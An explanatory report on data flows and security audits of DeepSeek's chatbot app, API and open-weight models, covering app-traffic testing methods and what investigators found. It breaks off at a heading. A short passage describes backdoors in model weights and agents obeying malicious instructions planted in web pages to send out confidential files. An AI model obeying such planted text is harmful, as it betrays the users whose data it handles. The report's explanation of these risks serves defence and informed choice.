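# Trust in AI models from Chinese developers: what DeepSeek's products collect, what can be checked, and what open weights change

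## Four ways to use a Chinese AI model, and who receives the data in each

People who use DeepSeek's models, and employers deciding whether to allow them, usually want to know who can see what users type. That depends mostly on where the model runs. The same model can run on DeepSeek's own servers, in an American company's data centre, or on a machine in the user's office, and different people receive the text in each case.

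DeepSeek is also the name of the company that makes the models, which is based in Hangzhou in eastern China. Most people outside the field first heard of it in January 2025, when it launched a chatbot app. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a congressional hearing that the app quickly rose to the top of the US Apple App Store (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported in early February that it had become the most downloaded app in the US.

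The company has released new models every few months since. On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on its website, in its app and on its service for programmers, and offered the model itself for download. In late November it was still the newest model on DeepSeek's (2026) online release list. The download comes under the MIT licence, according to Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*. That licence lets anyone use, alter and resell the files as long as they keep the copyright notice, and nobody has to register with DeepSeek or report back to it.

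The four ways of use below also apply to other Chinese developers. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and both companies have published models for download. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that a model from the phone maker Xiaomi was the top downloadable model in one widely used ranking on the day of its October survey. These developers' terms differ, however. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, plans a "no data retention" option for customers of its hosted platform, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). A user of Qwen or Kimi can therefore learn rather little from what investigators find in DeepSeek's app.

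### How widely people use these models

Good figures for use outside China are scarce. The legal scholar Christakis writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models, are based on a Chinese model. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.) His figure, from about early 2026, counts uploads regardless of how much each model is used, and some of the uploaders are presumably in China. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own figure of 155 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) processed a day on a single cluster of machines, but does not separate Chinese from foreign customers.

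In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Chinese models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track, but they gave no figure for it. The committees had questioned only three companies in detail, including Airbnb, so their finding of wide use rests partly on briefings and outside research. According to Smalley's (2026) summary of the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September, its off-peak price started at 15 cents per million input tokens.

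### Weights, prompts and the programs around them

A language model is a set of files containing numbers called weights, whose values are set during training. V4.1-Flash-1017 has about 552 billion weights. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model, lists the download in a format that uses roughly one byte per weight, so the files take up a little over half a terabyte. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

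To use a model's weights, a serving program has to load them, feed in the user's text and compute an answer by predicting one token after another. vLLM is one such program, and DeepSeek published its own, DeepInfer, in October 2026. This matters for privacy because the programs around the model are what send data over a network. When a chatbot app sends a phone's details to the app's maker, it does so through ordinary app code.

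The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It includes the question the user typed and usually the earlier conversation, any attached files, and hidden instructions added by the product's maker. If the model runs on a server, a computer that answers requests from other computers over a network, the whole prompt must be sent there. Encryption protects it on the way, but the program running the model has to be able to read it, so in an ordinary service whoever operates the server can read it too.

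Telemetry is data that a program reports about the device and its use, apart from anything the user types, such as the type of phone, the network address, and the time and length of a session. An API, or application programming interface, lets other programs send prompts to a model and receive its answers. A company that wants to put a model inside its own product uses the API instead of the app that people use to chat.

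An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, file access or a command line, that let it act as well as answer. Whoever runs the model receives more than what the user types, because an agent's prompts also contain whatever the agent reads. A programmer may ask for a bug fix in ten words, and the agent may then send dozens of source files to wherever the model runs.

### The four ways of use

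Suppose an employee wants a summary of a confidential contract.

If she uploads it to DeepSeek's app or website, it goes straight to the company. DeepSeek's privacy policy, last updated in February (DeepSeek, 2026), names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the controller, the party legally responsible for how the data is used. The company says it collects, processes and stores personal data directly in China. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the categories of user input, which include prompts, uploaded files, feedback and chat history. The company also collects telemetry such as the network address and device identifiers. As a Chinese company with its data in China, it is subject to Chinese law. Christakis argues that European data protection law also applies to users in the EU, because DeepSeek offers its service to people there. Whether European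 regulators can enforce that law is a separate question.

With the API, the employee may never learn that DeepSeek is involved. She uses a software firm's contract tool, which sends the contract to DeepSeek and returns the summary under the firm's own brand, so both companies receive the text. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) put the duties towards her on the software firm, which must publish its own privacy rules and find a legal basis for passing on her data. DeepSeek's privacy policy expressly excludes people in her position. The API terms have no clause of their own on whether DeepSeek may train models on what she sends. They place the contract between the two companies under mainland Chinese law and send disputes to the court at DeepSeek's registered office, as did an English version issued in January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025).

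The software firm can collect telemetry from the employee's device, while DeepSeek ordinarily gets the firm's account details, the address of the firm's server, and the time and size of each request.

The API can also run behind products that carry other companies' brands. In its October announcement, DeepSeek offered free web searches to API customers who work in Claude Code or Codex, coding tools from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. A programmer using one of these tools can therefore be sending requests to a Chinese server. The model behind the API can also change without any action by the customer. In October, requests to the existing name "deepseek-flash" began to reach the new version.

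A third-party host is a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. The MIT licence permits this without DeepSeek's involvement. NVIDIA (2026), the American chip maker, offers a DeepSeek model from the summer of 2026 on its platform, under NVIDIA's own trial terms and with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. A contract that the employee submits there goes to NVIDIA, and DeepSeek does not need to receive any of it. Instead of trusting DeepSeek, she has to trust the host's logging, staff and terms, and its assurance that it runs the model itself and does not forward requests to someone else. The model's answers will hardly help her check that assurance, because DeepSeek has published a component that gives other companies' installations the same API behaviour as its own.

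The remaining way is self-hosting, in which the employer downloads the weights and runs them on hardware it controls, so the contract stays on that hardware. Half a terabyte of weights needs a powerful server, though compressed versions of some models need less. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, a compressed copy of an older DeepSeek model, comes with instructions for starting a server at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, and for connecting an agent program to it. In that set-up, prompts between the agent and the model never leave the machine, but other data might. The download site receives a request for the files, the serving program may report usage statistics to its makers, and an agent that searches the web sends its queries to the search provider, which could be DeepSeek, since the company now sells access to its own search engine. The employer also controls updates,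 because the October version is a separate set of files and the old one keeps working until somebody replaces it.

| Way of use | Who receives the prompt | Who receives the telemetry | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek | DeepSeek and its service providers | China's; also the user's own data protection law where it covers foreign services |
| A product that uses DeepSeek's API | The product's maker, then DeepSeek | The product's maker; DeepSeek gets data about the maker's account and requests | China's for DeepSeek and its contract with the maker; for the maker, that of its own country |
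| Third-party host | The host | The host | That of the host's country, plus the host's terms |
| Self-hosting | Whoever runs the machine | Nobody outside, unless a program on the machine reports usage | That of the user's own country |

### Three separate worries

Warnings about Chinese AI often fail to distinguish three risks: data collection by the company, access to that data by the Chinese state, and harmful behaviour in the model itself. A measure that addresses one may not address the others. Berlin's data protection commissioner objected to DeepSeek in June 2025 over its storage of data on Chinese servers and the risk that Chinese authorities would gain access. The American committees' report of November 2026 is largely about models that US companies download and adapt, which need not involve DeepSeek's servers. An order from the US Department of Homeland Security excludes both the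 company and its models from federal civilian procurement.

The concern about collection by the company is what data DeepSeek gathers, how long it keeps that data and whether it trains new models on it. The same concern applies to any chatbot from any country. It arises in the app, on the website and through the API, and a credible promise to delete prompts immediately, like the option Zhipu has announced, would largely address it.

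To access user data, a state authority must also obtain it from the company that holds it. DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with law enforcement and public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. American companies' policies commonly contain similar wording, so the clause by itself proves little. It is harder to establish what Chinese authorities can demand and whether DeepSeek, as a company in Hangzhou, could refuse. If the model runs on a third-party host or the user's own hardware, DeepSeek does not receive the data, though a host is still subject to demands from its own government.

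Any harmful behaviour in the model's weights is present in all four ways of using it. The model might write insecure code, slant its answers on political subjects, or be easy to turn against its user. It might also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour somebody deliberately trained into it to appear only under a chosen condition. Christakis points to a US government evaluation from October 2025 in which testers ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, so DeepSeek's servers did not affect the results. As agents, the models were still far more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Such an agent, running on an employer's own server, could send a confidential contract to a stranger who had planted an instruction in a web page, without DeepSeek or the Chinese state receiving a copy.

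## How outsiders check what an app sends

DeepSeek's privacy policy lists the data the company says it collects. Outsiders have to test the app to find out what it sends, because developers write their own policies and fill in their own privacy labels in the app stores. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, warns that both kinds of document can be incomplete or wrong. They can also overstate what an app collects. Antil (2025), in *DeepSeek App*, noted that DeepSeek's policy covered keystroke patterns, but his company's tests of the Android app, run from California, did not detect any being collected. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, compared ten chatbots in May 2025 by counting the types of data that developers declared on their App Store pages, so its comparison doesn't show what the apps sent.

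### Recording the traffic

Traffic capture means recording what a device sends over the network, and to which addresses. A tester runs recording software on the phone or its Wi-Fi router, then uses the app normally. Most apps encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard that also protects web pages, so the recording does not reveal the contents. It usually reveals the name of each server, because the phone uses the name to look up the server's numerical address and then, in most cases, sends the name again unencrypted while opening the connection. The tester can also see how much data went in each direction, and when.

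A phone runs many programs at once, so the tester has to work out which app opened which connection. *What's on Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 mental health and life-coaching apps, used PCAPdroid, an Android program that passes the phone's traffic through itself and labels each connection with the app responsible. This method doesn't modify the app, so it works even on apps that resist closer inspection.

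Outsiders can roughly compare apps by how much data they send. In *An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (2026), Messenger sent five to ten times as much data as Signal or Telegram while the user had the app open. But the amount of data doesn't show what it contains. If a phone sends a few kilobytes to an analytics company just after the user submits a prompt, they could contain the prompt, or only the screen size and a record of button presses.

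### Getting past the encryption

Testers read the contents of an app's traffic with an interception proxy, a program that sits between the app and the server. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that confirms its identity. The phone accepts the certificate if an authority on its trusted list signed it. The tester adds their own authority to that list. The proxy can then present a certificate signed by that authority in place of the server's and decrypt what the app sends. It saves a copy, encrypts the data again and passes it to the real server.

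Checking what an app sends is fairly easy when it runs as a website, because the tester controls the browser. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited AI browser assistants by adding the certificate of mitmproxy, a free proxy, to Chrome's trusted list and starting each experiment with a fresh browser profile.

Phone apps are harder to check because many of them use certificate pinning, which makes the app accept only a particular certificate and ignore the phone's list. Pinning also protects users against criminals who get a false certificate onto a phone, so its presence is not evidence of wrongdoing. Testers can remove the check and rebuild the app, or switch the check off while the app runs. Georgiou and colleagues tried both methods on the 20 apps they could fully use. They decrypted the traffic of eight, but could see only server names for the other twelve. One of the twelve, Wysa,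 contains a library that looks for such testing tools and stops the app when it finds them.

Even decrypted traffic may be unreadable. *mopri* (2026), which describes a set of tools for app analysis, lists renamed fields, binary formats and a second layer of encryption among the obstacles. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) reports that 2,887 of 12,598 popular Android apps, or 23%, applied their own encryption to data they sent or stored. Of these, 1,719 used only this encrypted form to send at least one detail useful for tracking, such as the advertising ID or the phone's email address, so an interception proxy alone would have missed it.

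Some apps use custom encryption instead of TLS. According to Lawfare, researchers at Princeton and the Citizen Lab looked for it in 1,699 leading apps, more than 800 each from Google's Play Store and Xiaomi's Mi Store, which serves mainland China. *Protecting the network data of one billion people* (2025), a talk about the work at the 39C3 hacker conference, reports that 47.6% of the Mi Store apps and 3.51% of the Google ones used it. People outside China mostly get DeepSeek's app from Apple or Google, so the Mi Store figure is a poor guide to that app. But it does mean that anyone testing apps made for the Chinese market should expect traffic that a standard proxy cannot decrypt.

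### Reading the code and watching it run

Static analysis means reading an app's code without running it. Anyone can unpack an Android app and list the permissions it requests, the addresses written into it and the components its developer took from other companies. Georgiou and colleagues looked for trackers, components that report on users to analytics or advertising companies. They found at least one tracker that the privacy policy did not name in 24 of the 25 apps. When they ran 20 of the apps, 19 contacted at least one undisclosed tracking company, so in this sample the code was a good guide to whether an app did any undisclosed tracking.

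The trackers in an app's code are an imperfect guide to how much tracking it does. Talkie, a companion chatbot, had 21 trackers in its code but contacted eight advertising networks during the test. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, but developers often include a whole component and use only part of it, and some code runs only under conditions the tester never meets. Fortune reported such a case at DeepSeek. Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary confirmed that the login code pointed to a Chinese telecom company's systems, but saw no data go there in his own test. He thought the code was probably active for some users. Static analysis can also miss things, because an app can fetch new settings from its server after it starts, and the file the tester unpacked does not contain them.

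Runtime instrumentation means watching chosen functions inside the app as they run. With a tool such as Frida, the tester attaches a script that prints a function's input and output each time the app calls that function. If the function encrypts data, its input is the readable text, so the tester can read the data even if the app uses certificate pinning or extra layers of encryption.

NowSecure, a company that sells app testing, combined the two methods on DeepSeek's iPhone app in early 2025. Its researchers first read the code and found a function that saved user details with weak encryption. They then hooked Apple's standard encryption function, and their script printed the algorithm, the key and the data, a user ID the app had generated. They published the script so that others could repeat the test. Data that enters an encryption function does not necessarily leave the phone, and the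 name of the function found in the code suggests that the app was saving the ID there. A tester also sees only the functions they chose to hook.

Researchers can also check a web app by modifying the browser. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) used a version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, modified to log every call a web page's scripts make to the browser. They could see which company's script had read a chat's title and which request then transmitted it.

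### Looking up the owner of an address

Once testers know which addresses an app contacts, they can use public databases to look up who registered each one and where the server probably is. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues did this in March 2025 for the websites of five Chinese chatbots (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). DeepSeek's main address belonged to Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for other companies' websites, and was listed as being in the US and Canada. The other four (Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu's) all contacted servers in China. The lookup could identify only Cloudflare's relay, not the servers behind it, so DeepSeek appeared to have the weakest link to China of the five, even though the company says it stores personal data there.

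The registered owner of an IP address can also be misleading. DeepSeek's app and website both send analytics to apmplus.volces.com, which belongs to Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. When NowSecure looked up the domain, its IP address belonged to Level 3, an American telecom company. When Ablove and colleagues looked it up, the address belonged to a network registered as Zhejiang Taobao, with servers in the US and Australia. Neither lookup returned ByteDance. The domain name and Volcengine's own documents are better evidence of who receives the data, but they do not show where ByteDance stores it.

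Researchers also have to decide whether an address belongs to the app's developer or to an outside company. *AVP-Inspect* counts any address it cannot link to the developer as an outside one, so it sometimes mistakes a developer's second domain for another company's. Testers who rely on addresses alone can also make the opposite mistake. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) saw ChatGPT send data formatted for two analytics companies to an address on chatgpt.com, which such testers would have classified as ordinary traffic to OpenAI.

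### A worked example: following a marker

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an imaginary app, Pelican Chat, shares prompts with anyone besides its developer. She sets up a clean phone, installs her proxy's certificate, removes the app's certificate pinning and starts recording the traffic. Then she types, "Suggest a birthday present for my friend TEAL-OTTER-5829, who has asthma." Nobody else would send TEAL-OTTER-5829 by chance, so any copy of it in the traffic must come from her prompt. She waits for the answer, opens an older chat, returns to the new one and closes the app.

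She then decrypts the recording and searches everything the phone sent. A plain text search is not enough, because apps compress data or convert it to other formats before sending it. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed and decoded their recordings before searching them, and also looked for hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text, and nobody can read the text directly from it. If an app sends a hash of the whole prompt, the hash of the marker alone will not match it, so the tester has to search for both. She should also search for the title the app gave the chat, here "Gift ideas for a friend with asthma", because it reveals the friend's illness without containing the marker.

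Her results might look like this:

| Destination | Could she read the traffic? | Marker found? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican's own server | Yes | Yes | Nothing unusual, since the server needs the prompt to answer it |
| An analytics company | Yes | No, but the chat's title was there | The company learned what the chat was about |
| A device-profiling company | No, the data had a second layer of encryption | Unknown | She has to hook the encryption function and run the test again |
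| A crash-reporting company | Yes | No | It received no recognisable copy in this session |

Georgiou and colleagues typed the marker PURPLE-CANARY-1234 into twelve apps and could decrypt the traffic of five. In all five, the marker appeared in traffic to the app's own servers.

The tester can't trace the prompt any further, because a phone's traffic shows only the first hop. If Pelican's server forwards the prompt to the analytics company or to a government office, the copy travels between two data centres and never passes through the tester's phone, so no method in this section can detect it. Finding the marker in readable traffic to an outside company is much stronger evidence than not finding it, because it shows that the app sent the marker there.

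### What a clean result is worth

If the tester finds no leak, she will want to repeat the test, since the app might leak only now and then. Suppose it leaks in a fraction p of sessions and that the sessions are independent of one another. The chance that a single session is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

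(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate, is about 3/n. With 300 clean sessions, the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation). If the app leaked in more than 1% of sessions, 300 clean sessions in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

An upper bound of 1% on the share of sessions that leak data allows up to about 10,000 leaks a day in an app with a million daily sessions. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean sessions. After a single clean session, the exact formula gives a bound of 95%, which rules out little except a leak that happens every time. Most published audits cover one or a few sessions per app, so they are much better at finding constant behaviour than at ruling out rare behaviour.

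The larger problem is that p describes only the kind of session the tester ran. Suppose Pelican Chat copies every prompt to an outside company, but only on phones with a Chinese SIM card. If 2% of its users have one, the true leak rate is about 2%. A tester with an American SIM card will see 300 clean sessions and report a bound of 1%. Running 30,000 more sessions on the same phone would lower her bound even further below the true rate.

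Apps often send some data only under certain conditions, usually for innocent reasons. Antil found code for logging in through the Chinese messaging app WeChat in DeepSeek's Android app, but the option was unavailable from the US, so his tests could not show what it sends. Bekos and colleagues found three chatbot websites that sent a chat's title to outside companies only when the user switched from one chat to another. A test that stopped after the first answer would have missed this on all three. Georgiou and colleagues downloaded their apps in July 2026, and by July 28 Google Play had already replaced seven of them with newer versions. A developer can also use the server to change what an app sends, without issuing an update.

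Testers can deal with some of this by varying the conditions. In February 2025, shortly before their main measurements in March, Ablove and colleagues tried the same five chatbots from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The main chat servers were on the same networks as in the March tests, except for one extra Doubao server in Taiwan. Reading the code also helps, because a tester who finds a check for the phone's country knows which countries to try. Testers have little evidence to work from when a condition is checked on the server or is well hidden.

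### Comparisons of Chinese and American chatbots

Two academic studies from 2026 each used the same tests on Chinese and American chatbots. Both covered websites and examined what data reaches outside companies, but not what the developer itself receives.

Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots in the spring with one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", and recorded everything until the answer was complete. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three of those (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what a visitor saw. The researchers repeated the test in private mode where a chatbot offered one, and found that no outside company received chat content or the user's identity.

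Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot websites from the eastern US between 6 and 20 May. In each session, they entered two prompts and switched between the two chats. Twenty-one sites sent chat titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked a title or a prompt, and eight of those also sent the user's email address, in plain or hashed form, to the company that received the title or prompt.

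| Chatbot | What outside companies received: Jazlan and colleagues | What outside companies received: Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A chat identifier | Title and email, to ByteDance |
| Kimi | The prompt, through the page title, to Google | Title, prompt and email, to Google; title also to ByteDance |
| Qwen | The chat's web address | No title or prompt |
| ChatGPT | A chat identifier | Title to Meta, email to Google |
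| Claude | A word from the prompt, plus email and name, to the customer-support firm Intercom | No title or prompt |
| Grok | A chat identifier | Title to Google |
| Gemini | Nothing | No title or prompt |

The table shows no clear split by country. Kimi did badly in both studies and Qwen did fairly well, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek both passed on titles and email addresses. Unlike ChatGPT, DeepSeek sent both to the same company, which was Chinese, along with an identifier that let the company connect them. Gemini's record is clean partly because its page titles went to Google Analytics. Google owns both services, so neither study counted this as sharing with an outsider.

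The studies' results also differ. Jazlan and colleagues saw DeepSeek pass on only an identifier, and a few weeks later Bekos and colleagues saw it pass on the title and the email. The second team also switched between chats, but that doesn't explain the difference, because they saw DeepSeek's title leak as soon as they submitted a prompt. DeepSeek may have changed its site in between. Timing may also explain it, since the title leaks only if the site has written it before the tracker's script reads the page. For Claude, the first team saw more passed on than the second. Because there were so few sessions per chatbot, any single result in the table is less reliable than the general finding that leaks of this kind are common.

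Some of the results are already out of date because OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, removed the trackers in question while the second study was under way. Bekos and colleagues accepted all tracking when the sites asked for consent, and they tested from one country, so a European who declines cookies may expose less data.

Neither study covered phone apps, which is how many people use DeepSeek, and other recent work covers either American or Chinese products, but not both. Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè (2025), in *From Prompts to Packets*, recorded the Android traffic of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) reports trackers from Meta, Google and TikTok among four American chatbots. Taiwanese inspectors checked five Chinese apps against 15 security indicators in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek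 failed eight, the fewest of the five apps, and Alibaba's Tongyi failed eleven. The published scores cover only Chinese apps, so they don't show whether ChatGPT would have done better.

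## What investigators found in DeepSeek's app and website

According to its current privacy policy, dated 10 February 2026, DeepSeek collects the account details, prompts, and files that users provide, as well as their messages to customer support. It automatically collects network addresses, device identifiers, and usage logs, plus cookies on the website but not in the app. It may also receive data from other sources. DeepSeek stores this data in China and uses it for purposes that include running the service, preventing abuse, and training its models.

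DeepSeek keeps account details and prompts for as long as the user has an account. It can keep data longer to meet legal obligations or when it has a "legitimate business interest", and it gives no maximum period. Both the website and the app have a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which users can turn off to keep future chats out of training, according to *DeepSeek*, a guide from the Russian security company Kaspersky. To exclude earlier chats, users have to email DeepSeek and specify which ones.

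### How the policy has changed

DeepSeek disclosed in its May 2024 policy, well before its app became popular, that it stored data on servers in China. Christakis writes that a version dated 5 December 2024 did not mention this, but that claim is probably wrong. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025) lists storage in China among the policy's terms, and the law firm's note dates from January, when the December version should still have applied.

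In January 2025 the policy also let DeepSeek share data with advertising and analytics partners. Antil found that this section covered advertising identifiers, hashed email addresses and cookies. Neither the version issued on 14 February 2025 nor the current one has this section. DeepSeek now describes its outside analytics firms as service providers, which it says may handle personal data only on its instructions.

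In other respects the policy has become broader. A table in its section for European users lists the data DeepSeek uses for each purpose. In February 2025, the row on improving the service and training models listed prompts, messages to the company, device and network data, and logs. The current row adds account data, location data and cookies. The policy no longer rules out training models on account details, but the change doesn't prove that DeepSeek does this, because the row also covers studying how people use the service.

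The line in DeepSeek's policy that drew the most attention in early 2025 listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical data the company collected, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reported. This means how someone types, such as the pauses between keys, and not necessarily what they type. Typing rhythm can help a website tell people from bots or recognise a particular person. Antil's traffic test found no sign that the Android app collected it. Two later summaries of the policy, Kaspersky's guide and ExpressVPN's *Is DeepSeek safe*, list the device model, operating system and network address but don't mention keystrokes. DeepSeek has probably dropped the line, though the summaries may have left it out.

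### The early tests

Four companies examined DeepSeek's products in early 2025. Privado, where Antil is chief executive, and SecurityScorecard studied the Android app. NowSecure studied the iPhone app, and Feroot, a Canadian company, studied the website's login page. All four sell security or privacy products, so they had a commercial interest in alarming results, but they published server addresses and other details that outsiders can check.

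The four companies' findings could reflect careless engineering, ordinary commercial tracking or deliberate surveillance. Surveillance would be the most likely explanation if the app took data that a chatbot has no use for, such as a phone's contacts or text messages. None of the companies reported that it did. The explanations are harder to tell apart when the data would be useful to both an ordinary business and an intelligence agency.

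### Following one request

NowSecure ran the app on real iPhones but did not say which version. It published one captured request almost in full, showing what the app sent and how.

When a user opened the app for the first time, it contacted several servers to fetch its settings and register the phone. One request went to an address ending in "cloudconf" at fengkongcloud.com. Antil traced this domain to Ishumei, a Chinese company whose service profiles devices. The request contained:

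- the phone's language setting, which was English
- details of the device and its operating system
- a 20-character organisation ID, which appeared again in later requests.

The organisation ID probably identified DeepSeek, as Ishumei's customer, rather than the individual user. The request contained no prompt, since the user had not yet typed one.

The app then sent a second request with much more data, some of it compressed and encrypted, to a "deviceprofile" address at the same domain. The server replied with an encrypted device ID. Such a service usually builds a device fingerprint, a set of technical details that together identify one device. Ishumei could probably use the ID to recognise the phone the next time the app connected.

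Both addresses began with "http" instead of "https", so the app did not encrypt these connections with TLS. Anyone who ran a network along the way, such as a hotel or an internet provider, could read the first request and the unencrypted parts of the second. They could learn what kind of phone it was and, from the organisation ID, probably that it had DeepSeek's app installed. An attacker who controlled part of the network could also alter the data in transit. NowSecure acknowledged that no single item in the first request was very risky, but warned that many such items, collected over time, can identify a person.

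The unencrypted requests did not expose people's chats. In NowSecure's list of addresses the app contacted, the ones for logging in, sending prompts and loading old chats all begin with "https".

Carelessness is the most likely explanation for the missing encryption. When Antil tested the Android app a few days earlier, it contacted the same device-profile address over "https", so Ishumei's server could evidently accept encrypted connections. Surveillance is a poor explanation because the data was going to a Chinese company anyway. Anyone in China who could get it from Ishumei would gain nothing from the lack of encryption, which also exposed the data to American networks and criminals. NowSecure did point out that Chinese spies might benefit, because Salt Typhoon, a hacking group based in China, had broken into American internet providers in late 2024 and could have read or changed this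 traffic there.

Apple's App Transport Security guards against this mistake by blocking unencrypted connections from iPhone apps unless the developer makes an exception. Developers can make exceptions for individual domains, but DeepSeek had switched the protection off for the whole app, so an unencrypted connection could easily go unnoticed.

### Weak encryption and a stored password

NowSecure found that the app encrypted a user ID with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key that the developer had written into the code. Every copy of the app has the same key, so anyone who extracts it can decrypt the same data from other people's phones if they can obtain it. The app also left out the initialisation vector, a value that should change each time so that identical data doesn't produce identical encrypted text.

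DeepSeek may not have written the code for this. It belonged to a service called BDAutoTrackLocalConfigService, whose name suggests a ByteDance analytics component. DeepSeek was still responsible for including it. NowSecure withheld the full key to give the developer time to fix the problem.

The password problem was potentially more serious for users. NowSecure recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a cache file on the phone. Apple's networking software saves servers' replies in such a file by default, and DeepSeek's developers apparently had not turned this off. An attacker would usually need to hold the unlocked phone to read the file. Like the fixed key, this looks like an ordinary programming mistake. NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that simple errors like these usually mean there are more to find.

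SecurityScorecard reported similar weaknesses in version 1.0.8 of the Android app, including fixed encryption keys and the use of DES, the even weaker method on which Triple DES is based. Its researchers unpacked the app, ran it on a simulated Pixel 9 Pro, intercepted its traffic, and used Frida to monitor its functions and bypass certificate pinning. They concluded that the app did nothing malicious and stayed within its permissions.

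The details in SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* are less reliable than NowSecure's. The code shown as evidence of a fixed key uses "hardcoded_key" as the key, which looks like a textbook example rather than code from DeepSeek's app. The report also alleges overly broad file permissions, but the code it shows for this only checks whether a file exists. SecurityScorecard also reported permissions to read the phone's state and precise location. Antil listed all eight permissions in the version he tested, and neither was among them. The two may have tested different versions, but Antil's list is more complete.

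SecurityScorecard found that the app tried to detect debugging tools, including Frida, and closed itself when it found one. The company called this suspicious, and unusual for a developer that claims to be transparent. Other apps do it too, including Wysa, the mental health app that blocked some of the tests described earlier. Developers use such checks against people who copy or tamper with their apps as well as against investigators. SecurityScorecard's researchers got past the DeepSeek app's checks and finished their tests.

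### What went to ByteDance and other companies

Antil's test shows most clearly which company received which data. It used Privado's tool to simulate an ordinary user in California running the version of DeepSeek's Android app available on 27 January 2025. Several companies received device data, but only DeepSeek received prompts and files.

| Data seen leaving the phone | DeepSeek | ByteDance | Ishumei | Google |
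|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, files and images | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identifiers for the device, app or chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device model and operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Time zone | No | No | No | Yes |

In Antil's test, the app collected less than the policy allowed. He saw no advertising identifiers, for example. He tested only one version with one simulated user, so his result can't rule out wider collection elsewhere. He also warned that DeepSeek might collect more as it added features.

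ByteDance received its data through Volcengine, whose tools measure an app's performance and its users' behaviour. The iPhone app used Volcengine too. NowSecure found that the tracking data Volcengine processed included the phone's name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's first name by default. Hoog said some of this data was "on the edge of advanced device fingerprinting". NowSecure couldn't tell whether ByteDance only processed the data for DeepSeek or could also use it for its own purposes, which depends on the companies' contract and on what happens on ByteDance's servers.

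The iPhone app also exchanged data with Intercom, an American customer-support company. The data included whether the phone was running VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind people. A support tool may need this information to display properly, but the information also helps to distinguish one phone from another.

SecurityScorecard went further and claimed that data was going to domains linked to Chinese state-owned entities. Its evidence was that ByteDance's addresses belonged to networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom. Both are state-owned, but they are also two of China's main internet carriers, so many ordinary Chinese servers use their networks. At most, this shows that some of the servers were in China, not that either carrier received data for its own use.

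SecurityScorecard also seems to have misread some of the addresses. It swapped the network numbers of China Telecom (4134) and China Unicom (4808). It also converted one captured address from the code 2d08:e534 to 45.8.229.52. Swapping the two bytes in each half of the code gives 8.45.52.229, the address NowSecure recorded for a Volcengine server and traced to the American carrier Level 3. SecurityScorecard had probably captured the same server's address and read the bytes in the wrong order.

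The transfers to ByteDance look like ordinary commercial tracking. App developers commonly buy analytics from another company, and DeepSeek bought them from ByteDance, a large Chinese supplier. Users who don't want Chinese companies to have their data still have reason to object, because ByteDance also holds some of it.

### The China Mobile code

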